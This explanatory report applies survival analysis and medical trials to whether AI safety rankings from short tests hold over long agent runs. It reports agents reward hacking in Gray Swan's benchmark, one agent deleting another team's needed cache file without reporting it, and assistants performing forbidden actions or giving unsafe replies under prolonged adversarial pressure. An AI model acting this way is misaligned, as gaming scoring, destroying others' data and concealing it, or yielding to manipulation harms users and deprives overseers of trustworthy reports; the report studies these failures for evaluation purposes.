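# Whether model safety rankings measured over short horizons hold up in long deployments

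## What it means for a safety ranking to reverse with time

A safety ranking orders AI models by how often each one does something it should not do during a test. Evaluators give every model the same tasks and publish the share of runs that go wrong. Buyers then use the ranking to choose a model, often for work that lasts much longer than the test. For example, an agent (a model that acts by itself through software tools) may fix bugs or manage files for hours or days. A ranking that is accurate for the test can be in the wrong order for this longer work. Most of the vocabulary for this problem comes from medical statisticians, who have dealt with it for decades because the treatment that keeps more patients alive at six months sometimes keeps fewer alive at five years.

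Gray Swan, an AI security startup, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on December 1, 2026. It includes a benchmark that ranks 20 models on reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies a task's scoring without doing the task properly. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest score, 0.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon 8.0%. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared build cache, a store of files that several teams reuse. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team still needed and finished without filing a report.

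Gray Swan does not state on the tracker's main page how long a run in this test is, and Faisal gives no figure either. Gray Swan does specify the amount of exposure for some of the tracker's other benchmarks. For example, the chemical misuse score is the chance that a model's safeguards break "within one attempt". The 0.8% for cheating is the chance of cheating within a run of whatever length the 25 scenarios took. That is fine for comparing models on similar tasks but much less helpful to someone who wants to leave an agent working for a week. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on both independent tasks and chains of tasks, using chain length as a stand-in for longer work. This design at least makes it possible to check whether models rank in the same order on single tasks and on long chains.

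Sampling error is a separate problem from reversal over time. Claude Opus 5.5 tied with Fable 5.2 at 4.1%, and Faisal reports a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus. More repeats of a one-hour run would narrow that interval, but they would not measure how a model behaves in hour fifty.

### Hazard, survival and cumulative risk

A *run* is one continuous episode of a model's work, from its start to a failure, its natural end or the tester's limit. The *horizon* is the length of run over which the tester measures risk, in turns, tokens, actions or hours. A *failure* is whatever event the tester cares about, which in Gray Swan's benchmark is cheating.

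*Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003), an introduction for cancer researchers, describes the time to an event with two functions. The survival function S(t) is the probability of reaching time t without the event. For a model, this is the share of runs that have not failed by time t, and plotting it against run length gives the *survival curve*. The *hazard* h(t) is the rate of first failure at time t among runs that have not yet failed. A hazard of 0.02 per hour at hour 50 means that about 2% of the runs that have lasted 50 hours without failing will fail within the next hour.

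Either function determines the other. Cut a run into many short steps of length d. A run that is clean at the start of a step gets through it with a probability of about 1 − h(t)·d, and it must get through every step to reach time t, so these probabilities multiply. As the steps shrink, the product becomes

S(t) = exp(−H(t)),

where H(t), the accumulated hazard, is the area under the hazard between 0 and t. The *cumulative risk* at horizon t is then 1 − S(t), so long as no competing event, such as a crash or the completion of the task, can end the run first. Clark and colleagues offer a way to picture H(t): it is the number of failures one would expect by time t if failures could repeat. When H(t) equals 1, one expects a single failure, but the failures fall unevenly, and 37% of runs have none.

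Many runs also have not failed by the time testing stops. Statisticians call such a run *censored*. If the tester stopped it at ten hours, its time to failure is more than ten hours, but nobody knows how much more. A plain percentage of failed runs ignores when each run failed or was stopped. In a lung cancer trial that Clark and colleagues use as an example, 81.4% of patients relapsed after radiotherapy alone and 69.2% after radiotherapy with chemotherapy. They call these figures potentially misleading because they leave out how long patients stayed well before relapsing. The median time to relapse was 232 days in one group and 402 in the other. The percentage of runs in which an agent cheated likewise leaves out how long the agent ran before cheating.

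### Two models whose order changes

Suppose model A has a constant hazard of 0.01 per hour, while model B has a hazard of 0.002 per hour for the first ten hours and 0.02 per hour after that. These numbers are illustrative, though Klinglmüller, Fellinger and colleagues (2025) simulated clinical trials with similar stepped hazards in *A Comparison of Statistical Methods for Time-To-Event Analyses in Randomized Controlled Trials*.

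| Horizon | Accumulated hazard, A | Accumulated hazard, B | Cumulative risk, A | Cumulative risk, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.01 | 0.002 | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| 10 hours | 0.10 | 0.02 | 9.5% | 2.0% |
| 18 hours | 0.18 | 0.18 | 16.5% | 16.5% |
| 24 hours | 0.24 | 0.30 | 21% | 26% |
| 100 hours | 1.00 | 1.82 | 63% | 84% |
| 168 hours (a week) | 1.68 | 3.18 | 81% | 96% |

In a ten-hour test, B has about a fifth of A's risk. At hour ten, just as the test ends, B's hazard overtakes A's, making B the more dangerous of the two to keep running. By then B has accumulated 0.08 less hazard than A, and it loses 0.01 of that lead every hour afterward. The ranking therefore reverses at 18 hours, and B is the better choice for any shorter run.

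The horizon here is the length of one run, not the total amount of work. Suppose a buyer splits a hundred hours of work into ten separate ten-hour runs, and B's hazard drops back to 0.002 at each restart. B's accumulated hazard is then 10 × 0.02 = 0.2, and its chance of at least one failure across the whole job is 18%, against 63% for A. The ten-hour test therefore gives the right ranking for this job. This holds only if restarting removes whatever raised the hazard. If the danger came from the later stages of the job rather than the length of the run, splitting the work would not help.

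### Crossing hazards and crossing curves

When the survival curves of models A and B cross, their hazards must have crossed earlier. Both curves start at 1, since no run has failed at time zero. If B is ahead at some horizon, it has accumulated less hazard than A by then, so its hazard was lower for at least part of that time. B can only lose that lead if its hazard rises above A's before the curves cross.

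Hazards can also cross without the ranking reversing. Suppose a model C behaves like B for the first 15 hours and then settles at A's hazard of 0.01. C has the higher hazard between hours 10 and 15, but by hour 15 it has accumulated a hazard of 0.12, against A's 0.15. The gap stays at 0.03 from then on, so at 100 hours C's cumulative risk is 62% and A's is 63%. *Statistical Inference Methods for Two Crossing Survival Curves* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2015) quotes an earlier paper by Liu and colleagues for the stronger claim that hazards can cross many times without the survival curves crossing at all. Klinglmüller and colleagues warn that a statistical test that gives extra weight to some stretch of time can therefore find a lower hazard there even if survival is not better at any horizon.

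When one model's hazard overtakes another's late in a run, a safety team has reason to investigate but cannot yet conclude that the ranking has reversed. Whether it has also depends on how large the early lead was and how long the real runs will last.

Short tests with low failure rates tend to produce small leads in accumulated hazard, even when the percentages look very far apart. If each of Gray Swan's scores is treated as coming from a single hazard, H = −ln(1 − risk) gives an accumulated hazard of about 0.008 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.083 for Gemini 4 Neon. Neon's figure is about ten times Astra's, but Astra's lead is only 0.075. If Neon's hazard stayed at its average and Astra's jumped to twice that level just after the test runs ended, the order would reverse before the runs had become twice as long. Nothing in the published scores suggests that Astra's hazard does this, but the scores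 could not show whether it does.

### Why proportional hazards rule out a reversal

Much of medical statistics assumes *proportional hazards*, which means that the ratio of two hazards is the same at every moment. Under this assumption, rankings cannot reverse. If B's hazard is always c times A's, then B's accumulated hazard is also c times A's, and B's survival function is A's raised to the power c. If c is below 1, B has the lower cumulative risk at every horizon. Cox regression, the usual regression model for survival data, makes this assumption. *Personalized survival predictions via Trees of Predictors*, a study of heart transplants, points out that if a Cox model gives one patient a better chance than another at 3 months, it must also do so at every other horizon. Real survival curves can cross, because the features that matter most at 3 months are not the ones that matter most later.

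It is easy to assume proportional hazards without noticing. In the lung cancer trial, Clark and colleagues estimate a hazard ratio of 0.58 and read it as 42% less risk of relapse "at any point in time" for patients who had chemotherapy. That reading is correct only if the ratio was constant. Model B's hazard, however, is a fifth of model A's before hour ten and double model A's afterwards. A single estimated ratio would be some average of 0.2 and 2, and as Klinglmüller and colleagues point out, the weights in such an average depend on how long the study followed its subjects. A ten-hour test would give 0.2 and would not show the reversal. Anyone who reads "model B cheats a fifth as often as model A" as a fact about the models, without specifying a run length, has assumed proportional hazards or something close to it.

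Proportional hazards are sufficient for a stable ranking but not necessary. If two models' hazards converge over a thousand hours but never cross, their cumulative risks never cross either.

### Rising risk, changing gaps and changing order

People often run together three different claims about long runs.

Cumulative risk rises with the length of a run almost by definition, since accumulated hazard can level off but cannot go down. This holds even when the hazard itself is falling. Among 825 women with ovarian cancer in Clark and colleagues' data, the hazard of death was highest in the first year after diagnosis and then declined, but the cumulative risk still climbed to 71% by the fifth year. Finding that agents fail more often in longer runs therefore doesn't show which agent to prefer. Similarly, *Reward Hacking Benchmark* reports that models with almost no cheating on the standard tasks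 cheated more on harder variants. This result concerns difficulty rather than length, and the models could still rank in the same order on both sets of tasks.

Another claim is that the gap between models changes over time. This too can happen without any change in their order, even if their hazards are proportional. Suppose, only for the arithmetic, that each model in Gray Swan's ranking has a hazard that is constant over time and the same in every scenario.

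| Length of run | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Neon |
|---|---|---|---|
| As tested | 0.8% | 4.1% | 8.0% |
| 10 times as long | 7.7% | 34% | 57% |
| 100 times as long | 55% | 98% | over 99.9% |

The gap between Astra and Neon goes from 7 percentage points to 49 and then back to 45, while the ratio of their risks falls from ten to seven and then to less than two. Whether the models have grown apart or converged depends on which measure is used, even though the ratio of their hazards was constant throughout. Real scores would not scale up like this. A score near 4% could come from a single scenario in 25 in which a model always cheats, and then longer runs might add very little. Statisticians call such hidden differences in risk frailty. Real hazards can also change in ways the table does not allow. *Modeling survival in colon cancer*, a methodological review, describes hazards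 that start out equal and diverge, that converge on a common value, or that cross and then diverge again. Only hazards that cross can change the order of the cumulative risks.

The third claim is that the order changes, so that the model with the lower cumulative risk at the tested horizon has the higher cumulative risk over the length of the deployment. Only this claim would overturn a ranking, but the other two can still determine whether to deploy any model. A buyer who accepts at most a 5% chance of cheating per run would have to reject all three models in the second row of the table, even though Gray Swan's order is unchanged.

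In medicine, treatment rankings reverse over time often enough to take seriously. Li and colleagues cite a review by Kristiansen, which found that survival curves crossed in 47% of 175 survival studies in five leading journals. Some of those crossings must be noise, since the estimated curves of two equally good treatments will sometimes cross by chance. Only 31% of the studies with crossing curves reported testing the proportional hazards assumption, under which the true curves cannot cross.

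## Medical comparisons whose order changed with follow-up

In four large medical trials, the comparison between two treatments looked different late in follow-up than it had early on. Only one, a lung cancer trial, shows a clear reversal in cumulative risk. In another, an early lead faded to roughly a tie. In a third, a reversal was projected but not observed. In the fourth, a published time pattern turned out to rest on the wrong statistical test.

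### Early benefit with late failures

An abdominal aortic aneurysm is a bulge in the body's main artery that can burst and kill the patient. In open repair, a surgeon cuts into the abdomen and sews in an artificial vessel. In endovascular repair (EVAR), the surgeon threads a folded graft through an artery in the groin and opens it inside the bulge. The patient avoids a major operation, but the stretched wall of the aneurysm, called the sac, stays in place.

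Investigators in the British trial EVAR-1 recruited 1,252 patients aged 60 or over at 37 hospitals between 1999 and 2004, and randomly assigned 626 to endovascular aneurysm repair (EVAR) and 626 to open repair. Every patient had an aneurysm at least 5.5 cm across and was fit enough for either operation. *Unibody Endograft Using AFX 2*, the protocol of a later study, quotes the trial's first results, from 2004. Within 30 days, 9 of 531 patients (1.7%) in the EVAR group had died, against 24 of 516 (4.7%) in the open-repair group, so the early results favoured EVAR.

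Patel, Sweeting and colleagues (2016), in *Endovascular versus open repair of abdominal aortic aneurysm in 15-years' follow-up*, followed the patients until mid-2015, for an average of 12.7 years. Hazard ratios below 1 favor EVAR, and those above 1 favor open repair. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Time since assignment | Death from any cause | Death related to the aneurysm |
|---|---|---|
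| First 6 months | 0.61 (0.37–1.02) | 0.47 (0.23–0.93) |
| Beyond 8 years | 1.25 (1.00–1.56) | 5.82 (1.64–20.65) |

The late failures came mainly from the aneurysm sac, which EVAR leaves in place. If blood gets past the graft, pressure builds up in the sac, and it can burst years after an operation that looked successful. Patel and colleagues counted deaths from such ruptures after year eight and found 13 in the EVAR group and two in the open-repair group. They also saw more cancer deaths in the EVAR group, so ruptures may not explain all of the late difference in total deaths.

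The hazards crossed, but it is much less clear that cumulative risk did. Over the whole follow-up there were 9.3 deaths per 100 person-years with EVAR and 8.9 with open repair, a hazard ratio of 1.11 with an interval from 0.97 to 1.27. This is compatible with either a small reversal or a tie. The results of two similar trials suggest a tie. *Long-term Outcomes Associated With Open vs Endovascular Abdominal Aortic Aneurysm Repair* reports that the American OVER trial found no difference in long-term mortality after 14 years, and neither did the Dutch DREAM trial after 15. It also describes a study of Medicare patients by Schermerhorn and colleagues, who found higher mortality after EVAR during a period that began 60 days after surgery, but no overall difference at eight years.

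The early survival advantage wore away in all the trials. *Meta-analysis of individual-patient data from EVAR-1, DREAM, OVER and ACE trials* pooled the records of four trials and confirmed both the advantage and its erosion. It also found that patients of marginal fitness never had the early advantage. The 30-day result was therefore a poor guide to long-term survival, and for some patients even to short-term survival.

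Patel and colleagues recommended lifelong surveillance after EVAR, with a second intervention where necessary. They did not conclude that surgeons should abandon the procedure. Surveillance is a sensible response when late failures have a known mechanism and give some warning, but it would not help against late failures that nobody can foresee.

### An early harm and a doubtful late benefit

The Women's Health Initiative tested whether hormone therapy after menopause prevents heart disease. One of its trials enrolled 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 who had not had a hysterectomy. Of these, 8,506 took a daily tablet of estrogen plus progestin and 8,102 took a placebo, and neither the women nor their doctors were meant to know which. The investigators planned to follow the women for about 8.5 years but stopped the trial after an average of 5.2 years because the overall harms, which included breast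 cancer and stroke, outweighed the benefits.

The overall hazard ratio first reported for coronary heart disease was 1.29. In *Estrogen plus Progestin and the Risk of Coronary Heart Disease*, Manson, Hsia and colleagues (2003) revised it to 1.24 in the final analysis, after a few more months of data and a central review of the cases. They also broke it down by year, and the running totals below add up their yearly rates.

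| Year | Rate, hormones | Rate, placebo | Hazard ratio (95% interval) | Running total, hormones | Running total, placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50% | 0.29% | 1.81 (1.09–3.01) | 0.50% | 0.29% |
| 2 | 0.45% | 0.35% | 1.34 (0.82–2.18) | 0.95% | 0.64% |
| 3 | 0.23% | 0.19% | 1.27 (0.64–2.50) | 1.18% | 0.83% |
| 4 | 0.39% | 0.32% | 1.25 (0.74–2.12) | 1.57% | 1.15% |
| 5 | 0.41% | 0.28% | 1.45 (0.81–2.59) | 1.98% | 1.43% |
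| 6 and later | 0.37% a year | 0.56% a year | 0.70 (0.42–1.14) | | |

Averaged over the whole follow-up, the women's risk was about a quarter higher. The excess was 81% in the first year and less than that in each of the next four years. After the fifth year, the estimated risk was lower rather than higher.

The running totals do not show later protection outweighing the early harm. After five years the hormone group was 0.55 percentage points behind. Manson and colleagues report that the cumulative rates did not begin to converge until year six. From then the hormone group gained 0.19 points a year, and at that rate it would have drawn level near the end of year eight. That projection is based on thin data, since by year seven only 1,339 women in the hormone group and 988 in the placebo group were under observation.

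The late hazard ratio is doubtful. Its confidence interval includes 1, and Manson and colleagues warn against reading much into it. It was partly due to a rise in the placebo group's rate. By the end, 42% of the hormone group and 38% of the placebo group had stopped taking their tablets, so many women counted in the hormone group's late figures were no longer taking hormones. When the investigators excluded events that occurred more than six months after a woman stopped taking her tablets, the overall hazard ratio rose from 1.24 to 1.50.

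Selection could also make hormones look protective in later years even if they were not. If hormones brought on early heart attacks in the most susceptible women, the women left in that group by year six would be hardier than those left on placebo. In *Revisiting the hazards of hazard ratios through simulations and case studies*, Abrahamowicz, Beauchamp and colleagues (2025) found that a hidden yes-or-no susceptibility could make a harmful treatment look protective in this way, but only when the susceptibility was very common and multiplied the hazard about twentyfold.

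The yearly pattern also changed considerably between the two analyses. The first analysis included 286 cases of heart disease. Its ratio for year five was 2.38, and a test for a trend over time found none. The final analysis included 335 cases. Its ratio for year five was 1.45, and the trend was statistically significant (p = 0.02). A few dozen events were enough to change how the risk appeared to vary over time, even in a trial of more than 16,000 people.

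Some researchers think the late benefit is real for a subset of women. The review *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk* calls this the timing hypothesis, because most of the women in the trial started hormones long after menopause and those who start sooner may have a different risk. I.M. Matters' *Combination hormones for menopause don't reduce CHD risk* (2010) describes a reanalysis that compared continuous use with no use. Among women within ten years of menopause, the curves for survival free of heart disease crossed at about six years, with an interval from two years to ten. The hazard ratio over the first eight years was 0.64, with an interval from 0.21 to 1.99, so the data are consistent with a large benefit, no effect or a doubling of risk. In the main trial, the hazard ratio rose with years since menopause, from 0.89 to 1.22 to 1.71, but Manson and colleagues could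 not distinguish that trend from chance.

Kidney transplants are a much better example of an early harm with a late benefit. Abrahamowicz and colleagues cite a study of more than 40,000 dialysis patients on a waiting list. In the first weeks after the operation, patients who received a kidney from a deceased donor had 2.8 times the hazard of death of those still waiting, which the surgery explains. From one year on, they had 0.3 times the hazard. In a comparison that ended after a month, staying on dialysis would have looked safer.

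### Opposite effects in hidden subgroups

Gefitinib, sold as Iressa, is a pill that blocks EGFR, a protein that drives the growth of some tumors. The Iressa Pan-Asia Study (IPASS) compared it with chemotherapy in 1,217 East Asian patients who had advanced adenocarcinoma of the lung and had never smoked or used to smoke lightly. According to *Updates in non-small cell lung cancer*, one group took 250 mg of gefitinib a day until the cancer progressed, and the other received paclitaxel and carboplatin every three weeks for at most six cycles. The main outcome was progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grew or the patient died.

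In the IPASS trial, the overall hazard ratio was 0.74 in favor of gefitinib over chemotherapy. But *Epidermal growth factor receptor (EGFR) mutation and personalized therapy* reports that gefitinib was worse than chemotherapy at three months, level with it at six and better at twelve. *Advances in molecular-based personalized non-small-cell lung cancer therapy* gives median progression-free survival as 5.7 months for gefitinib and 5.8 for chemotherapy. At twelve months, 24.9% of the gefitinib group and 6.7% of the chemotherapy group were still free of progression. The ranking therefore depended on when it was measured, and it reversed in cumulative risk as well as in hazard. Bouliotis and Billingham (2011), in *Crossing survival curves*, use IPASS as their example of a trial that reported a single hazard ratio where its validity was questionable.

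The investigators had planned an exploratory analysis of EGFR mutations. *Review of EGFR TKIs in Metastatic NSCLC, Including Ongoing Trials* reports that 437 patients had usable tumor samples, of whom 261 (about 60%) had a mutation. In patients with a mutation, gefitinib roughly halved the hazard of progression or death compared with chemotherapy (hazard ratio 0.48, confidence interval 0.36 to 0.64). In patients without one, gefitinib nearly tripled the hazard (hazard ratio 2.85, confidence interval 2.05 to 3.98), according to the trial's main 2009 paper. Tumor response showed the same pattern. *Epidermal Growth Factor Receptor Tyrosine Kinase Inhibitors for Elderly Patients* gives response rates of 71.2% for gefitinib and 47.3% for chemotherapy among patients with a mutation, and 1.1% and 23.5% among those without.

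A small calculation shows how two fixed effects can produce a crossing. Suppose chemotherapy has the same constant hazard in everyone, with a median of six months. Let gefitinib multiply that hazard by 0.48 in the 60% of patients with a mutation and by 2.85 in the other 40%. The share of patients free of progression is then:

| Time | Chemotherapy | Gefitinib, mutation | Gefitinib, no mutation | Gefitinib, all |
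|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 71% | 85% | 37% | 66% |
| 6 months | 50% | 72% | 14% | 49% |
| 12 months | 25% | 51% | 2% | 32% |

Hazards are proportional within each subgroup, so the better treatment for any given patient never changes. The curves for the whole trial still cross just before month seven. Patients without a mutation progress quickly on gefitinib, which lowers its curve at first. Once most of them have progressed, the rest of the curve mainly reflects patients with a mutation.

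The crossing point also depends on which patients are in the trial. If only 20% had a mutation, the same arithmetic would put the crossing at about 27 months. Although the drugs would work as before, a trial in that population would probably show chemotherapy to be better, with no crossing.

The mutation does not fully explain the IPASS curves. Median progression-free survival on chemotherapy was 5.8 months. At a constant hazard, about 24% of chemotherapy patients would have been free of progression at twelve months, but only 6.7% were. Their average hazard between the median and month twelve must therefore have been about 2.7 times the average before the median, whereas the same calculation for gefitinib gives a slight fall. A likely reason is that chemotherapy ended after at most six cycles, around month four, while gefitinib continued. Some of gefitinib's late advantage may come from that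 difference.

The comparison is also limited because the mutation results come from little more than a third of the patients, and the drug that did better on one outcome did not do better on overall survival. Among patients with a mutation, median overall survival was nearly the same, at 21.6 months with gefitinib and 21.9 with chemotherapy, most likely because patients switched drugs after their cancer progressed.

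*Visualizing Time-Varying Effect in Survival Analysis* (Huang and Tian, 2022) shows an even larger swing between two treatments for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, using patient-level data rebuilt from published curves. One treatment was 18 percentage points ahead at about twelve months and ended up 18 points behind, yet the average hazard ratio was 0.94, which looks like no difference. The hazards crossed at about month 18, but the treatment's accumulated advantage began to shrink only after about month 32. The two groups came from separate trials, so differences between the patients may explain some of the swing. The case still illustrates the delay between crossing hazards and a reversal, which here was more than a year.

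### A late onset that the data did not establish

The three-year APPROVe trial tested in 2,586 patients whether 25 mg a day of rofecoxib, a painkiller Merck sold as Vioxx, would stop bowel polyps from coming back. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004 after the trial found an excess of heart attacks and strokes. In the cardiovascular results, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2005, 46 patients on rofecoxib and 26 on placebo had a confirmed clotting event, a relative risk of 1.92.

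The paper also claimed that the two groups had similar rates for the first 18 months and that the extra risk became apparent only afterward. This mattered to people who had taken the drug for less than 18 months, because it suggested that they had been safe.

This claim was based on a test of whether the hazard ratio changed with time, which gave a p-value of 0.01. In 2006 the journal published a correction. According to the paper's methods, the test used the logarithm of time, but the analysts had used time itself. The test described in the methods gave a p-value of 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05, and the correction removed the statements about 18 months.

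The two versions of the test check for different patterns over time because they scale time differently. On a plain scale, the step from month 1 to month 2 is the same size as the step from month 35 to month 36. On a logarithmic scale, it is as large as the step from month 18 to month 36. Neither scale is wrong in itself, but with 72 events in total, the choice between them determined whether the time pattern counted as significant.

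The correction left the overall excess risk in place but removed the grounds for calling the first 18 months of rofecoxib use safe. When few events occur early, the two curves can lie close together in that period even if the early risks differ. The correction did not prove that rofecoxib was dangerous from the first day, because a p-value of 0.07 is not evidence that the hazard ratio was constant.

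A claim that an AI agent "is safe for the first eight hours" would need the same scrutiny. Its strength would depend on how many failures the testers saw before hour eight, and whether they chose that cutoff before or after looking at the curves. In APPROVe, people could have used the 18-month figure to justify short courses of the drug. An agent's eight-hour figure would probably become a limit on run length, which would give false comfort if the early risk were unmeasured rather than absent.

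### How often this happens

Kristiansen's figure of 47% is still the most direct estimate of how often survival curves cross in medicine, but it comes from five leading journals, which are not a random sample of medical comparisons. The figure also includes crossings in the curves as drawn, even when the curves cross only in the first few weeks and then separate for good, or cross at the far right, where a handful of patients remain.

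The share of studies in which the better treatment really changes within a horizon that matters to patients must be lower than 47%, though the review does not show by how much. EVAR-1 and the Women's Health Initiative suggest it could be much lower, because both are famous for effects that changed with time, yet neither establishes a reversal in cumulative risk. Using 47%, or any medical rate, as the prior probability that two AI models will swap ranks would also be a mistake, because nothing links the frequency of crossings in studies of surgery, drugs and tumors to their frequency between language models.

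### What carries over to AI models

The arithmetic carries over completely, since it does not depend on what is failing. The causes carry over as hypotheses to check.

EVAR-1 suggests looking for things a model leaves in place early in a run that can fail later. For example, an agent might record a wrong assumption in its notes, pass all its early checks, and act on that assumption forty hours later. Restarting the agent with the same notes would not help. The transplant study suggests the opposite pattern, in which a model fails mostly during setup, perhaps by mishandling permissions, and then works steadily. A short test would overstate such a model's failure rate over a long deployment. The chemotherapy results in IPASS suggest a third possibility, a safeguard that works for only part of a run, such as an instruction that drops out of the model's context after some hours.

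Hidden subgroups may be the most relevant cause, because safety tests nearly always average over scenarios. If one model were always safer than another in long coding tasks and always more dangerous in tasks involving money, their pooled curves could still cross. The crossing would depend on the mix of scenarios in the test, as it depends on the share of patients with mutations in IPASS. For a buyer whose work is all coding, the coding curve is more useful than the pooled one.

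Evaluators can find such subgroups much more easily than doctors can. Doctors can't give the same patient both an open and an endovascular repair and compare the outcomes, so trials randomize, and the IPASS investigators could only compare groups of patients with similar tumors. An evaluator can put two models through the same scenario from the same starting point, fifty times each. If one model fails in 48 of its runs and the other in none, the evaluator can see that they differ in that scenario without a statistical model of hidden susceptibility. Evaluators also choose who stops treatment. About two in five participants in the Women's Health Initiative stopped taking their tablets, while a model under test stays the same until the run ends.

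One patient's ruptured aneurysm does not make another's more likely, so 1,252 patients provide close to 1,252 independent pieces of evidence. Copies of a model, however, share the same weights and therefore the same flaws. Repeated runs of one scenario show how the model behaves in that scenario but little about how it behaves in others. If an evaluator runs 25 scenarios 20 times each, and the correlation between runs of the same scenario is 0.5, the usual correction for clustered data divides the 500 runs by 1 + 19 × 0.5, which leaves the equivalent of about 48 independent runs. A confidence interval that treated all 500 runs as independent would be about a third of its proper width.

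Late failures can also do more harm when agents share the same weights. The sac ruptures in EVAR-1 were spread over years and hospitals, so surgeons could learn from the first ones. If a thousand copies of an agent start the same kind of job on the same morning and share a weakness that appears around hour thirty, many of them may fail the next afternoon.

Long follow-up also takes less time for models than for patients. Patel and colleagues published their 15-year results in 2016, for patients the trial had recruited between 1999 and 2004. An evaluator can observe a week-long run in a week, so there is much less excuse for not having the long-run data. But a developer can replace a model within months, and a late hazard measured on the old version may not apply to the new one.

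## What AI safety tests show as runs get longer

Only a handful of studies score several models at more than one length, and their longest safety conversations run to about a hundred messages, far short of a week of autonomous work. In a test of 13 models, the ranking stayed the same at every length. In other studies, some pairs of models changed places, but most of those changes are small enough to be noise or depend on what the researchers counted as a failure.

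### A ranking that held for fifteen turns

*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri et al., 2026) tests 13 models as workplace assistants with tools to use and policies to follow. Another model plays the user. In the adversarial runs, it pursues something the policy forbids and adapts each message to what the assistant has just done. The runs average 14.7 turns, each made up of a user message and the assistant's response. The main measure is unsafe completion, the share of runs in which the assistant carries out or enables a forbidden action. The paper checks the record of executed actions, so an assistant's claim to have done something does not count as doing it.

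| Model | 1 turn | 4 turns | 8 turns | Full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1% | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1% | 3% | 5% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2% | 5% | 8% | 12% |
| GPT-4.5 | 3% | 7% | 11% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 11% | 17% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 7% | 14% | 22% | 29% |
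| Gemma 3 12B | 10% | 20% | 30% | 38% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12% | 24% | 33% | 41% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15% | 28% | 38% | 47% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 18% | 35% | 47% | 58% |

Every model fails more often in longer runs, but their ranking stays the same. The hazards of some pairs are close to proportional. Mistral Large 3's accumulated hazard is 3.9 times GPT-4o's after one turn, 3.7 times after four, 3.4 times after eight and 3.5 times over the full run. The ratio changes more for other pairs. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accumulated hazard rises from 39% of GPT-4o's to 51%, which is far from enough to change their order.

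The one-turn test cannot rank the five safest models because it puts them all at 0% or 1%. Over the full run they range from 2% to 8%, with no ties, but some of the gaps may be due to chance. Asif and colleagues collected more than 2,500 runs, or about 190 per model if spread evenly. At that number, Claude Opus 4.6's 4% and GPT-5.6 Terra's 8% would be about 8 and 15 failures, a difference that could be chance. A buyer can safely conclude that Mistral Large 3 is a worse choice than any of these five, but can't be sure which of the five is best.

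The timing of the failures is less clear. Asif and colleagues emphasize late failures. Of the 16 unsafe runs they plot, none failed in the first four turns and only half had failed by turn 11. But in the table above, half of GPT-4o's failures had happened by turn four, and its hazard was highest on the first turn. The table covers many more runs, so it deserves more weight. It suggests that a short test catches a good share of the failures, at least for the weaker models.

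The models' safety ranking also stayed the same in a variant where the simulated user could not see the assistant's replies and so could not adapt to them. Unsafe completions fell by between a third and three-quarters, depending on the model. Repeating runs also raised the chance of seeing at least one failure. GPT-4o failed in 23% of test configurations when Asif and colleagues ran each one once, and failed at least once in 42% when they ran each one five times.

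BLINDSPOT is good evidence that a short-horizon safety ranking can hold in longer runs, but only up to about 15 turns and only for assistants that someone is trying to mislead. The newest models it tests are from the GPT-5.6 family, so it does not cover GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 from Gray Swan's ranking.

### Partial swaps under longer pressure

In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) tested three open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, in much longer conversations. They used two harmful requests, one for specialized medical advice and the other for information about building weapons. Another copy of the model under test played a user who kept pursuing the request, and an automatic classifier labeled each reply safe or unsafe. They measure depth by counting messages from both sides, so the reply at depth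 11 is the assistant's sixth and the reply at depth 101 is its 51st.

| Share of replies judged safe | Depth 1 | Depth 11 | Depth 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1: Llama-3.2-3B | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| Prompt 1: GPT-OSS-20B | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| Prompt 1: Gemma-4-26B | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Prompt 2: Llama-3.2-3B | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| Prompt 2: GPT-OSS-20B | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| Prompt 2: Gemma-4-26B | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.36 |

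In Salmani and Lewis's tables, Llama starts ahead of GPT-OSS on the first prompt but falls behind it at both later depths. On the second prompt, all three models start tied, and the order that appears by depth 11 still holds at depth 101, with Llama first. Salmani and Lewis chose not to rank the models, because they included several only to check that the decline in safety was not specific to one model.

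The results have no error bars, but the sample sizes help in judging how far to trust the swap in rankings. The first-turn rates in the short test come from about 20 replies per model and prompt, two from each of ten random seeds. With 20 replies each, Llama would have given 20 safe replies and GPT-OSS 18, and two equally safe models would differ by that much about half the time. The first-turn rates in the long test are identical to those in the short test, and all are multiples of 0.05, so they probably come from the same 20 replies.

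By depth 11 there are 20,480 replies per model and prompt, but they all branch from ten starting points. The three-point gap between GPT-OSS and Llama would be distinguishable from noise only if the correlation between replies with the same seed were below about 0.004, which is very low for replies that share most of their history. The six-point gap at depth 101 is stronger evidence. It comes from 2,500 conversations per model, 50 for each of 50 seeds, and would be distinguishable from noise at any correlation up to about 0.1. GPT-OSS may therefore be safer than Llama late in these conversations, but there is little reason to think it was less safe at the start.

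The setup also makes any comparison between the three models unfair. Each model was tested against a copy of itself, so a model that is better at pressing a request would look less safe. Testing all three against the same adversary would remove this problem.

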